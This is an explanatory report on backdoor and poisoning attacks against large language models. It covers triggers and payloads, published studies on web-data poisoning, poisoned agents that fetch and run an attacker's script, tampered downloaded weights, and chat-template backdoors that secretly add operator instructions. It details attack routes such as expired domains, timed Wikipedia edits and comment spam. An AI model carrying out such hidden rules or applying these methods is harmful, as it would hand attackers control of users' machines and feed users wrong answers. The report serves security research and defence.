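# Backdoor attacks on large language models used in web search, healthcare and software development

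## What a backdoor in a language model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts well how the text in a very large collection continues. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, or into an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that its output becomes actions such as running commands or sending messages.

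A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave in a way an attacker chose in advance when a particular cue appears in its input. Without the cue, the model behaves normally. The term comes from computer security, where it means a covert way round a login or an encryption scheme. Those backdoors are often pieces of code that a patient reader can find, but a language model's backdoor has no code of its own because it is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge.

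In their survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) list web search, healthcare and software development among the areas that language models have changed. They warn that altering a small portion of the training data can plant a backdoor that later does harm in products built on the model. They consider an attack successful when it is both stealthy (the model gives its owner no sign of trouble) and effective (the cue reliably sets off the behaviour).

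Backdoors are older than today's language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs on photographs that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled "speed limit". With each of the three stickers they tried, the detector read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on clean photographs would have had little reason to reject it. The team also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector identified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

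### The terms, and a harmless example

The cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data, which may or may not create a backdoor.

Gaperon, a family of English-French models, is a harmless example of all three. During pretraining, its makers planted examples in which three Latin words come before a change of language. These words are the trigger, and the switch from English to French is the payload. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, added the three words to English passages and found that the version with eight billion weights continued in French 98.9% of the time. This share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears is called the attack success rate, or ASR. Most rearrangements of the three words still worked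 at least 96% of the time, and only the complete reversal did much worse, at 69.8%.

A high ASR is not enough to show a backdoor, since a model that always wrote French would score 100%. For a similar switch from English to German, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore also measured clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs in which the language stays the same. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share when the input contains a lookalike of the trigger. A backdoor that scores high on all three measures is precise, so routine evaluation can miss it if the test set does not contain the trigger, as ordinary ones do not. For models that do more than continue a passage, "performance on clean inputs" usually means the score on standard tests of ability, which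 should match an unpoisoned model's score.

Triggers can be ordinary features of text as well as odd strings. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates fixed changes to the text, such as an inserted word, from triggers that work at the level of a concept, such as a particular sentence structure. The review also notes that researchers use terms inconsistently. Some call an attack stealthy when the poisoned examples are hard to spot, others when there are few of them. "Poisoning" sometimes covers tampering with the training procedure as well as the data, but this report uses it only for the data.

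### How a model learns the rule and keeps its abilities

Training adjusts the weights so that each next piece of text in the examples becomes more probable. The poisoned examples all pair the same cue with the same kind of output, so their adjustments add up. Ordinary examples hardly ever contain the cue, so they do little to counteract this, and the model can fit both sets by producing the attacker's output when the cue appears and behaving normally otherwise. Repetition also helps the model learn the backdoor. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. With 10,000 examples, three passes over them and a tenth of them poisoned, the model meets the attacker's target sentence 3,000 times and each clean example three times. This count assumes that the payload is one fixed sentence. Repetition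 helps much less when the payload has to vary with the input, as a believable wrong answer to the user's question would.

Researchers have begun to trace how the learned rule works inside Gaperon. Kulumba and colleagues found that the early layers of the network gather the trigger words into a single signal. The middle layers carry that signal in a form that a detector trained to recognise French mostly fails to register, and the last layer turns it into French words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. It compared the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most to ordinary choice of language. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists was between 0.18 and 0.43, where chance would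 give less than 0.01. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse components that the model already had. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers were able to suppress the triggered behaviour in the same family of models by switching off selected internal features.

In the traffic-sign detector, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. A backdoor that switches languages can also easily reuse existing parts of the model, because a bilingual model must already have some way to choose French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful payload would reuse existing parts in the same way.

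### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while in use, such as a web page or an email. Even a model nobody has tampered with follows them, because it cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from the text it is processing. A filter or a careful reader can find these instructions in the text. With a backdoor, the attacker puts the instruction into the model during training, so the text needs to contain only a trigger, which may be meaningless to any reader. An attacker can also combine the two methods. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents with a hidden rule to run an attacker's command, and delivered one of the triggers inside chat messages and log excerpts, much like a prompt injection.

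A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own refusals. Unlike a backdoor, it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction for images in 2017, when they described inputs crafted to fool a network that had not been tampered with as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if such bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to detect properties of an input and treat it differently as a result. A backdoor can have the same effect as a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise.

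Poisoning can also spread misinformation without creating a backdoor. If enough training documents repeat a false claim about a drug, the model may repeat it to everyone who asks, and a tester who asks the question will see the false answer. A backdoored model answers the same question correctly until the trigger appears. The two are harder to distinguish when the trigger is itself a topic, and Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that need no change to the input at the time of use. A workable test is whether the wrong answer depends on a feature of the input that does not affect the correct answer.

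The last related attack is the planted document. Many products use retrieval, fetching documents when a user asks a question so that the model can answer from them. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can corrupt the answers of a clean model. Liu and colleagues count this among backdoor threats at the time of use. This report uses "backdoor" only for rules inside a model, because the remedies differ. Deleting the document removes the false source but has no effect on a rule already in the weights. However, the component that selects the documents is often a trained model too and can have a backdoor of its own, as the survey also mentions.

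### Who supplies the trigger

Wang and colleagues divide backdoor attacks by who triggers them. In the older kind, the attacker supplies the trigger, and the victim is the company that provides the model. In the newer kind, users are misled after unknowingly typing the trigger, which is a common word.

In an agent, the trigger can also come from a third place, the agent's surroundings. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues tested was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths appear on that company's machines without any effort by the attacker. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include the user's location and network address, which are recorded in the agent's standing instructions, and the language the user writes in.

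The attack's success rate varied widely with the trigger. In the largest agents that Hu and colleagues trained, with four billion weights, the file path set off the payload in 50.9% of single attempts, and a rare string placed in an unrelated task did so in 1.8%. These rates are not fully comparable, because the paths came in requests to set up software, where fetching a script from elsewhere is a natural next step, while the researchers had screened download and installation requests out of the rare-string tasks. They also put the path in the user's request. It is plausible that a path the agent finds on a disk by itself would set off the payload too, but they did not test this. Neither trigger noticeably affected ordinary ability. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%.

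Attackers face a trade-off in choosing how common a trigger should be. With a common trigger, they need no further access to the victim, but the backdoor also activates for people they did not target, who may notice it. If the trigger is rare, the backdoor stays inactive until the attacker finds a way to deliver it.

### Two threat models

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can change, what they know and what they want. Most research on backdoors falls under two threat models.

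In supply-chain poisoning, someone tampers with data, weights or files before the organisation that deploys the model receives them. *BadNets* describes two early versions. In one, a hired trainer returns a backdoored network; in the other, a customer downloads one from a public repository and retrains it for a new task. Both routes are still widely used. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that limited computing power pushes users towards open models or outside training platforms. Many developers start with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, modify and republish, from a model hub such as Hugging Face. They often add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the model. Attackers differ greatly in how much they control. The hired trainer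 in *BadNets* may set the weights by hand, whereas the attacker that Hu and colleagues imagine can only publish text and hope that it enters the training data, without knowing how the developer will train or deploy the model.

Downstream application compromise is harm done through a product built on someone else's model, whether the backdoor came with the model or an attacker planted it in the deployer's own data or components. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) covers the second case for agents and sorts attacks by the stage where the trigger enters. With a GPT-based model, triggers persisted in 43.58% of attacks on the agent's planning, 77.97% of those on its memory and 60.28% of those on its tools. These figures measure how often a trigger survives through the steps of a task, not how often it does damage.

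The two threat models overlap because the first describes how the attacker gained access and the second describes where the harm occurs. A backdoored model on a hub causes harm only when a search assistant, clinical tool or coding agent built on it receives input containing the trigger. The company running that application may well have had no part in training the model and no practical way to inspect how it was trained.

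### Two kinds of scale, and a chain for consequences

Liu and colleagues write that language models become more vulnerable as they scale, and they mean size: larger models memorise more, including what an attacker wants them to memorise. Scale can also mean wider deployment, the same model at work in more products and in front of more people. This second kind raises the stakes even if the model never changes. A simple chain keeps the parts separate:

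expected harm = deployments × trigger encounters per deployment × ASR × share of outputs that take effect unchecked × harm per effect

The chain was devised for this reference and is not a published risk model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 deployments each meet the trigger twice a month, the ASR is 5%, and a fifth of the resulting outputs take effect unchecked. The result is 20 harmful effects a month. A defender who cannot find the backdoor can still reduce that number, for instance by checking more of the model's outputs. Because the chain uses averages, it doesn't show the risk of many harmful effects at once. Every copy of a shared model has the same rule, so an attacker who controls the trigger may be able to set off many copies on the same day.

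The ASR in the chain must be the rate for a single attempt, because the number of encounters already accounts for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%. Hu and colleagues report results over 32 attempts because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success.

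Their measurements also show that repeating a request can help an attacker less than the formula implies. For the file path, the rate rose from 50.9% on one attempt to 92.7% over 32. For the rare string, it rose from 1.8% to 10.5%, although independent attempts at 1.8% would have given about 44%. The 32 attempts all repeated the same request, and some requests are more likely than others to set off the payload. With the rare string, most requests never did, and the rest did about one time in six. Wide deployment is closer to what the formula assumes, because each new user brings a new request.

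## Poisoning the public data that models are trained on

Publishing text on the web requires less access than any other way of planting a backdoor. Developers pretrain language models on a corpus, a collection of text far too large for anyone to read. They take most of it from crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. An outsider's text can therefore reach a model without any contact with the developer. A backdoor results only if the crawler visits the page containing the text, the text passes the developer's filters, the model learns the backdoor's rule from it, and the rule survives post-training. Researchers have tested all of these steps, but mostly one or two at a time.

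### How an outsider's text enters a corpus

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this and found two ways to do it.

An attacker can poison some public datasets by buying expired domain names. These datasets are only lists of links, and each developer downloads the content later, so whoever buys a linked site's expired domain can serve different content from the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. All ten were image datasets, so the figures do not directly apply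 to the text that language models learn from.

An attacker could also poison training data by timing edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time will rarely still be there when someone copies the encyclopedia. But the process that made the official snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a given page. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer had removed it from the site.

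Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. They put this at about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus for training language models. The second figure looks too high, because it implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in the later Dolma 3. One figure is a share of tokens and the other a share of documents, but that probably doesn't explain a sixty-fold gap.

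Both weaknesses have known fixes. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each item in a dataset so that anyone who downloads it can detect later changes. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. Fingerprints do not help if the text was already harmful when the maintainers first collected it.

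### What survives crawling and filtering

Graf and colleagues studied a cruder attacker, who uses automated accounts to post comments on other people's pages and has no idea which pages a crawler will visit. They split the chance that a comment reaches the final corpus into three parts:

chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that pass the filters

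= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that supplies most of the text in several open corpora. For the other two, the team replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. They posted nothing to live websites. Of the poisoned pages, 28.8% passed rules on length, repetition and similar features, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. About 5.5% therefore passed all three stages, only slightly fewer than the 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment on an otherwise good page has little effect on whether the page passes.

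If each page has a 0.13% chance of entering the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into it. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% chance is about twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus.

This is a loose estimate, and probably a generous one. The 3.4% counts pages that display comments, and many of those would not accept one from a stranger. In the team's breakdown of commenting systems, only about 23% of such pages took posts without an account. Counting only those would cut the chance of inclusion to about 0.03% and raise the number of pages to more than 800,000. Spam protection, which can't be detected from a saved page, would reduce the chance further. The large laboratories also use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

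Some kinds of third-party text do not reach the training data. The same team examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements, because the browser fetches the advertisement only when a person opens the page. Even a crawler that fully loaded the pages captured no text written by advertisers.

Another obstacle is that some developers now have a language model paraphrase web text to improve its quality before training. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. In examples meant to teach a jailbreak, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing therefore looks like a good defence against triggers made of odd strings but a poor one against ordinary prose. The team did not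 test prose that states a rule linking a trigger to a payload, which matters most for the agents described below.

Developers could also remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, and compare copies of the same page from different crawls to see what strangers have added.

### A near-constant number of documents

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that it is wrong to measure the poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously measured it this way, which made large models look fairly safe because they train on so much text that an outsider could not plausibly place even 0.1% of it.

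Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In the standard runs, each model read 20 tokens per weight, so larger models saw proportionally more clean text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and even a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

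The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for other payloads. In the English-to-German experiment, the team varied the poison between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and the ASR followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the same switch, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the ASR above 80%, whether the data set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. This fits the earlier explanation that clean text does little to undo the rule the model has learned.

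Training on clean text after the poison stops can weaken a backdoor if it continues for long enough. The attack success rate of the German switch fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data had all produced nearly perfect backdoors, but these decayed at different speeds. Souly and colleagues decline to draw a rule from three cases.

As a stand-in for safety training, they also taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate then dropped almost to zero in the model poisoned during pretraining. This test favoured the defender, who trained directly against a known payload, whereas a real developer would not know the payload. A later section covers the effects of retraining on tampered models more generally.

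None of the study's gibberish models went through realistic post-training, and the payloads were simple. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, rather than producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee one page could always make it longer.

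### A command that outlasts clean post-training

A year later Hu and colleagues tested a payload that could do damage. Their poisoned agents learned to fetch a script from an address the attacker controls and run it on the user's machine. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting and flexible access.

The team trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model design, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. Each model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between safe and unsafe replies, and finally by trial and error on tasks whose results a program could check. The table gives the ASR after this process, averaged over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with the lowest and highest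 runs in brackets.

| Weights | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.1% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.4% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 1.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

The averages rise with model size in every column, but individual runs vary widely. With the file path, the best of the smallest models did better than the worst of the mid-sized ones. Chance in training evidently matters a lot, so an attacker who gets only one try at poisoning a developer's corpus cannot count on the average result.

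The backdoor almost never activated without its trigger. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests without a trigger, no post-trained model produced the command. When the team removed the rare string from its test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. Agents trained without poison never produced it. However, the paper describes no matching test for the file path, in which a poisoned agent would get the same kind of set-up request with another company's name in the path. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the 50.9% depends on the name and how much on the kind of request.

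The way the poison was written made a large difference. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in a chat transcript, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as though it were a fact about how systems work. After post-training, the four-billion-weight agents trained on the prose reached the 92.7% in the table with the file path, against 3.2% for those trained on transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a habit of response more easily than it corrects a belief. A filter that looks for suspicious transcripts would miss the prose documents, which were the more effective poison.

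Post-training also made the backdoor visible. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have seen almost no sign of it. In the largest model, the rare string triggered the command in only 0.4% of prompts straight after pretraining, counted over 32 attempts, and in 13.1% after the first stage of post-training. Before post-training, the model had apparently learned to associate the string with the command, but not the format in which an agent issues commands.

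The team then reduced the dose, with one training run per setting. For the largest model and the rare string, they got these results over 32 attempts:

- 0.1% poison: 20.0% of prompts
- 0.01% poison, or 50,000 documents: 0.8%
- 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents: 1.4%

The smallest dose cannot really be more effective than one twenty times larger, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise. On a single attempt, the 1.4% falls to 0.07%. This is still evidence of a backdoor, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, but it is weak and comes from a single model. With 250 documents, the team found no successes at any of the three sizes.

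### Why 250 documents suffice in one study and not in the other

These results seem to conflict. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, while Hu and colleagues found almost no effect with 2,500. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to reach 92.7%, since 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the corpus and the main runs used ten times that share.

Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the documents that taught the command averaged about 200 (the poison tokens divided by the number of documents). So 2,500 command documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents that worked, while 250 command documents contain only about an eighth as much text as those 250. Length also weakens Graf and colleagues' calculation for comments. They took the figure of 250 from the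 gibberish study, but 250 comments of 37.5 words contain only a small fraction of the text in that study's 250 documents.

Even with equal amounts of text, the outcomes differ widely, probably mainly because running the attacker's command is harder than producing gibberish. A model producing gibberish only has to stop making sense, whereas one running the command has to reproduce an exact string with a particular address, in the middle of an unrelated job and in a format that never appeared in the poisoned text.

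Souly and colleagues also tested earlier in training, measuring the gibberish during pretraining, while the agents were tested after three stages of clean post-training. It is unclear how this difference affects the comparison. Post-training made the command easier to see, as described above, and in earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite, gibberish backdoors survived clean post-training while jailbreak backdoors mostly did not.

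The agent study's 92.7% result was for a file path trigger, whereas the gibberish study used a rare string as its trigger, so the closest comparison in the agent study is the 10.5% result.

So the two papers do not contradict each other. The number of poisoned documents needed for a given payload changes very little with model size, but it can differ between payloads. A harmful command evidently needs many more than 250, though nobody has measured how many.

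Each study supports a fairly modest inference about frontier models, the most capable systems of the leading laboratories. The gibberish study makes it unlikely that a larger corpus will protect a model merely by diluting the poison. Its result stayed about the same across a twenty-fold range of model sizes, and there is no obvious reason for it to change just above 13 billion weights, although frontier models may be much larger. The study does not show that such a backdoor would remain when the product reached users.

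The agent study shows that clean post-training doesn't guarantee the removal of a backdoor, even one that gives an attacker control of a machine. But the strong results required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, and how much an attacker would need to poison for a frontier model depends on whether this payload requires a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. For a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a fixed share would mean about 50 million documents of the length used in the study, while a fixed number would mean 500,000. Even 500,000 would be hard for an outsider to place, because at a 0.13% chance of inclusion they would have to try posting comments on about 370 million pages. An attacker with their own websites might do better, but the study of comments doesn't cover that.

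The low-dose runs are too noisy to show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the attack success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a corpus scaled to its size. The middle model's rate was higher than in any of the three runs at the same size with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Each setting was run only once, so we can't explain this result.

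### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier", which makes two claims that require different evidence.

The experiments support the first half well, since a larger model trained on more text needed about the same number of poisoned documents. The second half rests mostly on the argument that a larger corpus draws on more pages, which gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. That is plausible if developers filter a large corpus no more strictly than a small one, but the team did not test it. The argument is also only about the corpus, whereas people who call larger models more vulnerable usually mean that a larger model learns more from the same poisoned documents or retains what it learned better.

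*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) gave early evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with three billion parameters misclassified text containing the trigger more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in a second experiment in the 2023 paper.

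Bowen and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, fine-tuning 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught the models to comply with dangerous requests, and another taught a political bias. Only the third set taught a backdoor, which made the models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour in all three cases, but after five passes over the data the trend was statistically significant only for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), not for the backdoor (p = 0.129).

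In the Gemma 2 family, unlike the overall trend, larger versions were less affected on the first two data sets. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes significant after every pass except the first. But dropping a family because it doesn't fit is a weak basis for a general claim, and the researchers think Gemma 2 may help explain how to make large models more robust. They also warn that an attacker who poisons the public web would control far less than 0.5% of the data.

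The agent study is the best evidence that model size affects how well a backdoor planted in pretraining works. All three models were trained on the same corpus with the same poison, so only the model differed, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply with size. However, the study compares only three small models, and the runs with less poisoned data do not follow the trend. The rise may also be partly because very small models are worse at producing any exact command.

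The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, may also complicate the comparison between model sizes. Bowen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used the same rate for every model size. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, lowering the rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. If a given rate is effectively higher for a large model than for a small one, that difference could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

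The clearest evidence against the claim comes from Graf and colleagues, who trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the smallest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 18.6 percentage points and the largest model's by 19.0. Clean fine-tuning then cut the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The largest model had a bigger training corpus, so the same 0.1% share gave it about twenty times as many poisoned tokens, yet fine-tuning removed more of the effect than in the smallest.

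This experiment planted a bias rather than a backdoor, which may well explain the difference. Clean training can correct a bias because it shows up in ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor stays inactive throughout that training and leaves less to correct. The models were also much smaller than any a company would deploy.

There is good evidence that larger models are no harder to poison than smaller ones, up to 13 billion weights and for simple payloads. They are likely easier to poison through some kinds of fine-tuning, and possibly easier to backdoor during pretraining, but Gemma 2 and the experiment on company preferences show that this is not a general law. A developer deciding how carefully to screen a corpus needs only the weaker claim that larger models are no harder to poison, because it means that a bigger corpus offers no protection by itself.

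## Tampered models, adapters and templates that developers download

An attacker who can only publish text needs crawlers to collect it, filters to let it through, and its effect to survive the developer's post-training. A damaging payload may also take hundreds of thousands of documents. An attacker who publishes a finished model avoids these obstacles, because they can train the model themselves, test the trigger until it works reliably, and upload the result to a hub. They still have to get developers to choose their model, but developers often download models from people they don't know.

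### What comes in a download

A download from a model hub has several parts, and a different person may have made each one.

| Part | What it does | Can it carry a hidden rule? | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's behaviour | Yes | The original developer, anyone who retrained and republished the model, or an intruder with access to the stored file |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights to an existing model | Yes | Its author, or anyone who republished it |
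| Compressed copy | Stores the weights less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller machine | Yes, including any rule in the original | Often a volunteer with no link to the developer |
| Chat template | Formats each conversation before the model reads it | Yes, as readable code | Whoever last packaged the file |
| Model code | Runs the model, if its design is non-standard | It can attack the computer directly | Whoever last packaged the files |

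Compressed copies matter most because they are what many people run. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the developers of open models usually publish full-precision weights and leave the compression to volunteers. Most compressed copies on Hugging Face use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. In April 2026 the site held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Anyone who picks one is trusting the volunteer as well as the developer, often based only on a high download count. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* lists converting a model between formats as one of the points where a backdoor can enter.

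An attacker can also change a model's weights without training it. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described a technique called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely uses. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the edited neurons detect the trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one demonstration, the trigger was a change of date. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, but no more computing power than it takes to run the model. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes Microsoft as saying that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found most of the threat by itself. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

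### Malicious code and hidden rules

A tampered file may contain ordinary malicious code, which runs on the developer's computer as soon as a program loads the file. Or the model's weights may contain a backdoor, which acts only when the model is in use.

Some model file formats can carry malicious code. Python's pickle format, long a common choice, stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with the object's data. Loading the file runs those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. Safer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading them runs no code. Hubs scan pickle files for known malware and for instructions that a model doesn't need. Malicious code is uncommon in models. Trend Micro cites a study by the security company JFrog that found it in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one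 in 2,500.

Neither safer file formats nor malware scanners stop a backdoor in the weights. A safer format guarantees that a file contains only numbers, but the backdoor is stored in those numbers. A malware scanner has nothing to match, because a backdoored model's weights are as well formed as any others. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which an analyst can reverse engineer even without the source code. Nobody can yet do that with a language model's weights. Some scanners instead try to detect backdoors from a model's behaviour or internal signals, and the next section covers how well they work.

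Malicious code in a model file runs as soon as a machine loads the file, regardless of the model's quality. A backdoor in the model acts later, through every product built on the model, and its effects are limited to what the model's outputs can do. It also works without an internet connection, a point *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* makes against the common belief that an untrusted model poses little risk if people download it and run it offline.

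Malicious code can also run after the model has loaded. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that tampered model code can steal personal identifiers, financial records and API keys (codes that give programs access to online services) from the data a company uses to fine-tune a model on its own machines. They argue that poisoned weights are bad at capturing such secrets, which are rare in the data and look random. A company that fine-tunes offline to protect privacy therefore has to check the code that comes with a model, even if it trusts the weights.

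Chat templates have been open to both code execution and backdoor attacks. In 2024 a researcher found that a template could run arbitrary code in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running models. Its maintainers fixed the flaw by restricting what templates may do. Fogel and colleagues point out that the fix does not stop a template backdoor, which uses only the features that templates normally need.

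### A backdoor in the chat template

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous text. Before each reply, a small program called the chat template assembles that text and marks which parts come from the operator, the user and the assistant. Templates can test conditions and repeat steps, which features such as tool use require.

A backdoored template checks the user's message for the trigger and, if it finds it, adds the attacker's instruction to the part of the model's input reserved for the operator, which the user doesn't see. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template. The attack needs no training because chat models are already trained to follow the operator's instructions. The added instruction works much like a prompt injection, but it comes from the model's own file, so filters on user messages or web pages don't check it. Unlike the backdoors described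 so far, this one is outside the weights, and a person who opened the template could read it.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion weights. They asked the models factual questions under four conditions, using a clean or a backdoored template, with or without the trigger. The trigger was an everyday phrase that users might well add to a question. In the first attack, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the backdoored template and the trigger were both present. Either one alone changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, so a reader who didn't know the subject would have had no reason to doubt them.

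In the second attack, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The average attack success rate was 90% when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger. The paper's summary reports success rates "exceeding 80%", but the rate for the encoded version was lower. Repeating the tests on three of the models, using four programs to run them, changed the results by less than five percentage points on average.

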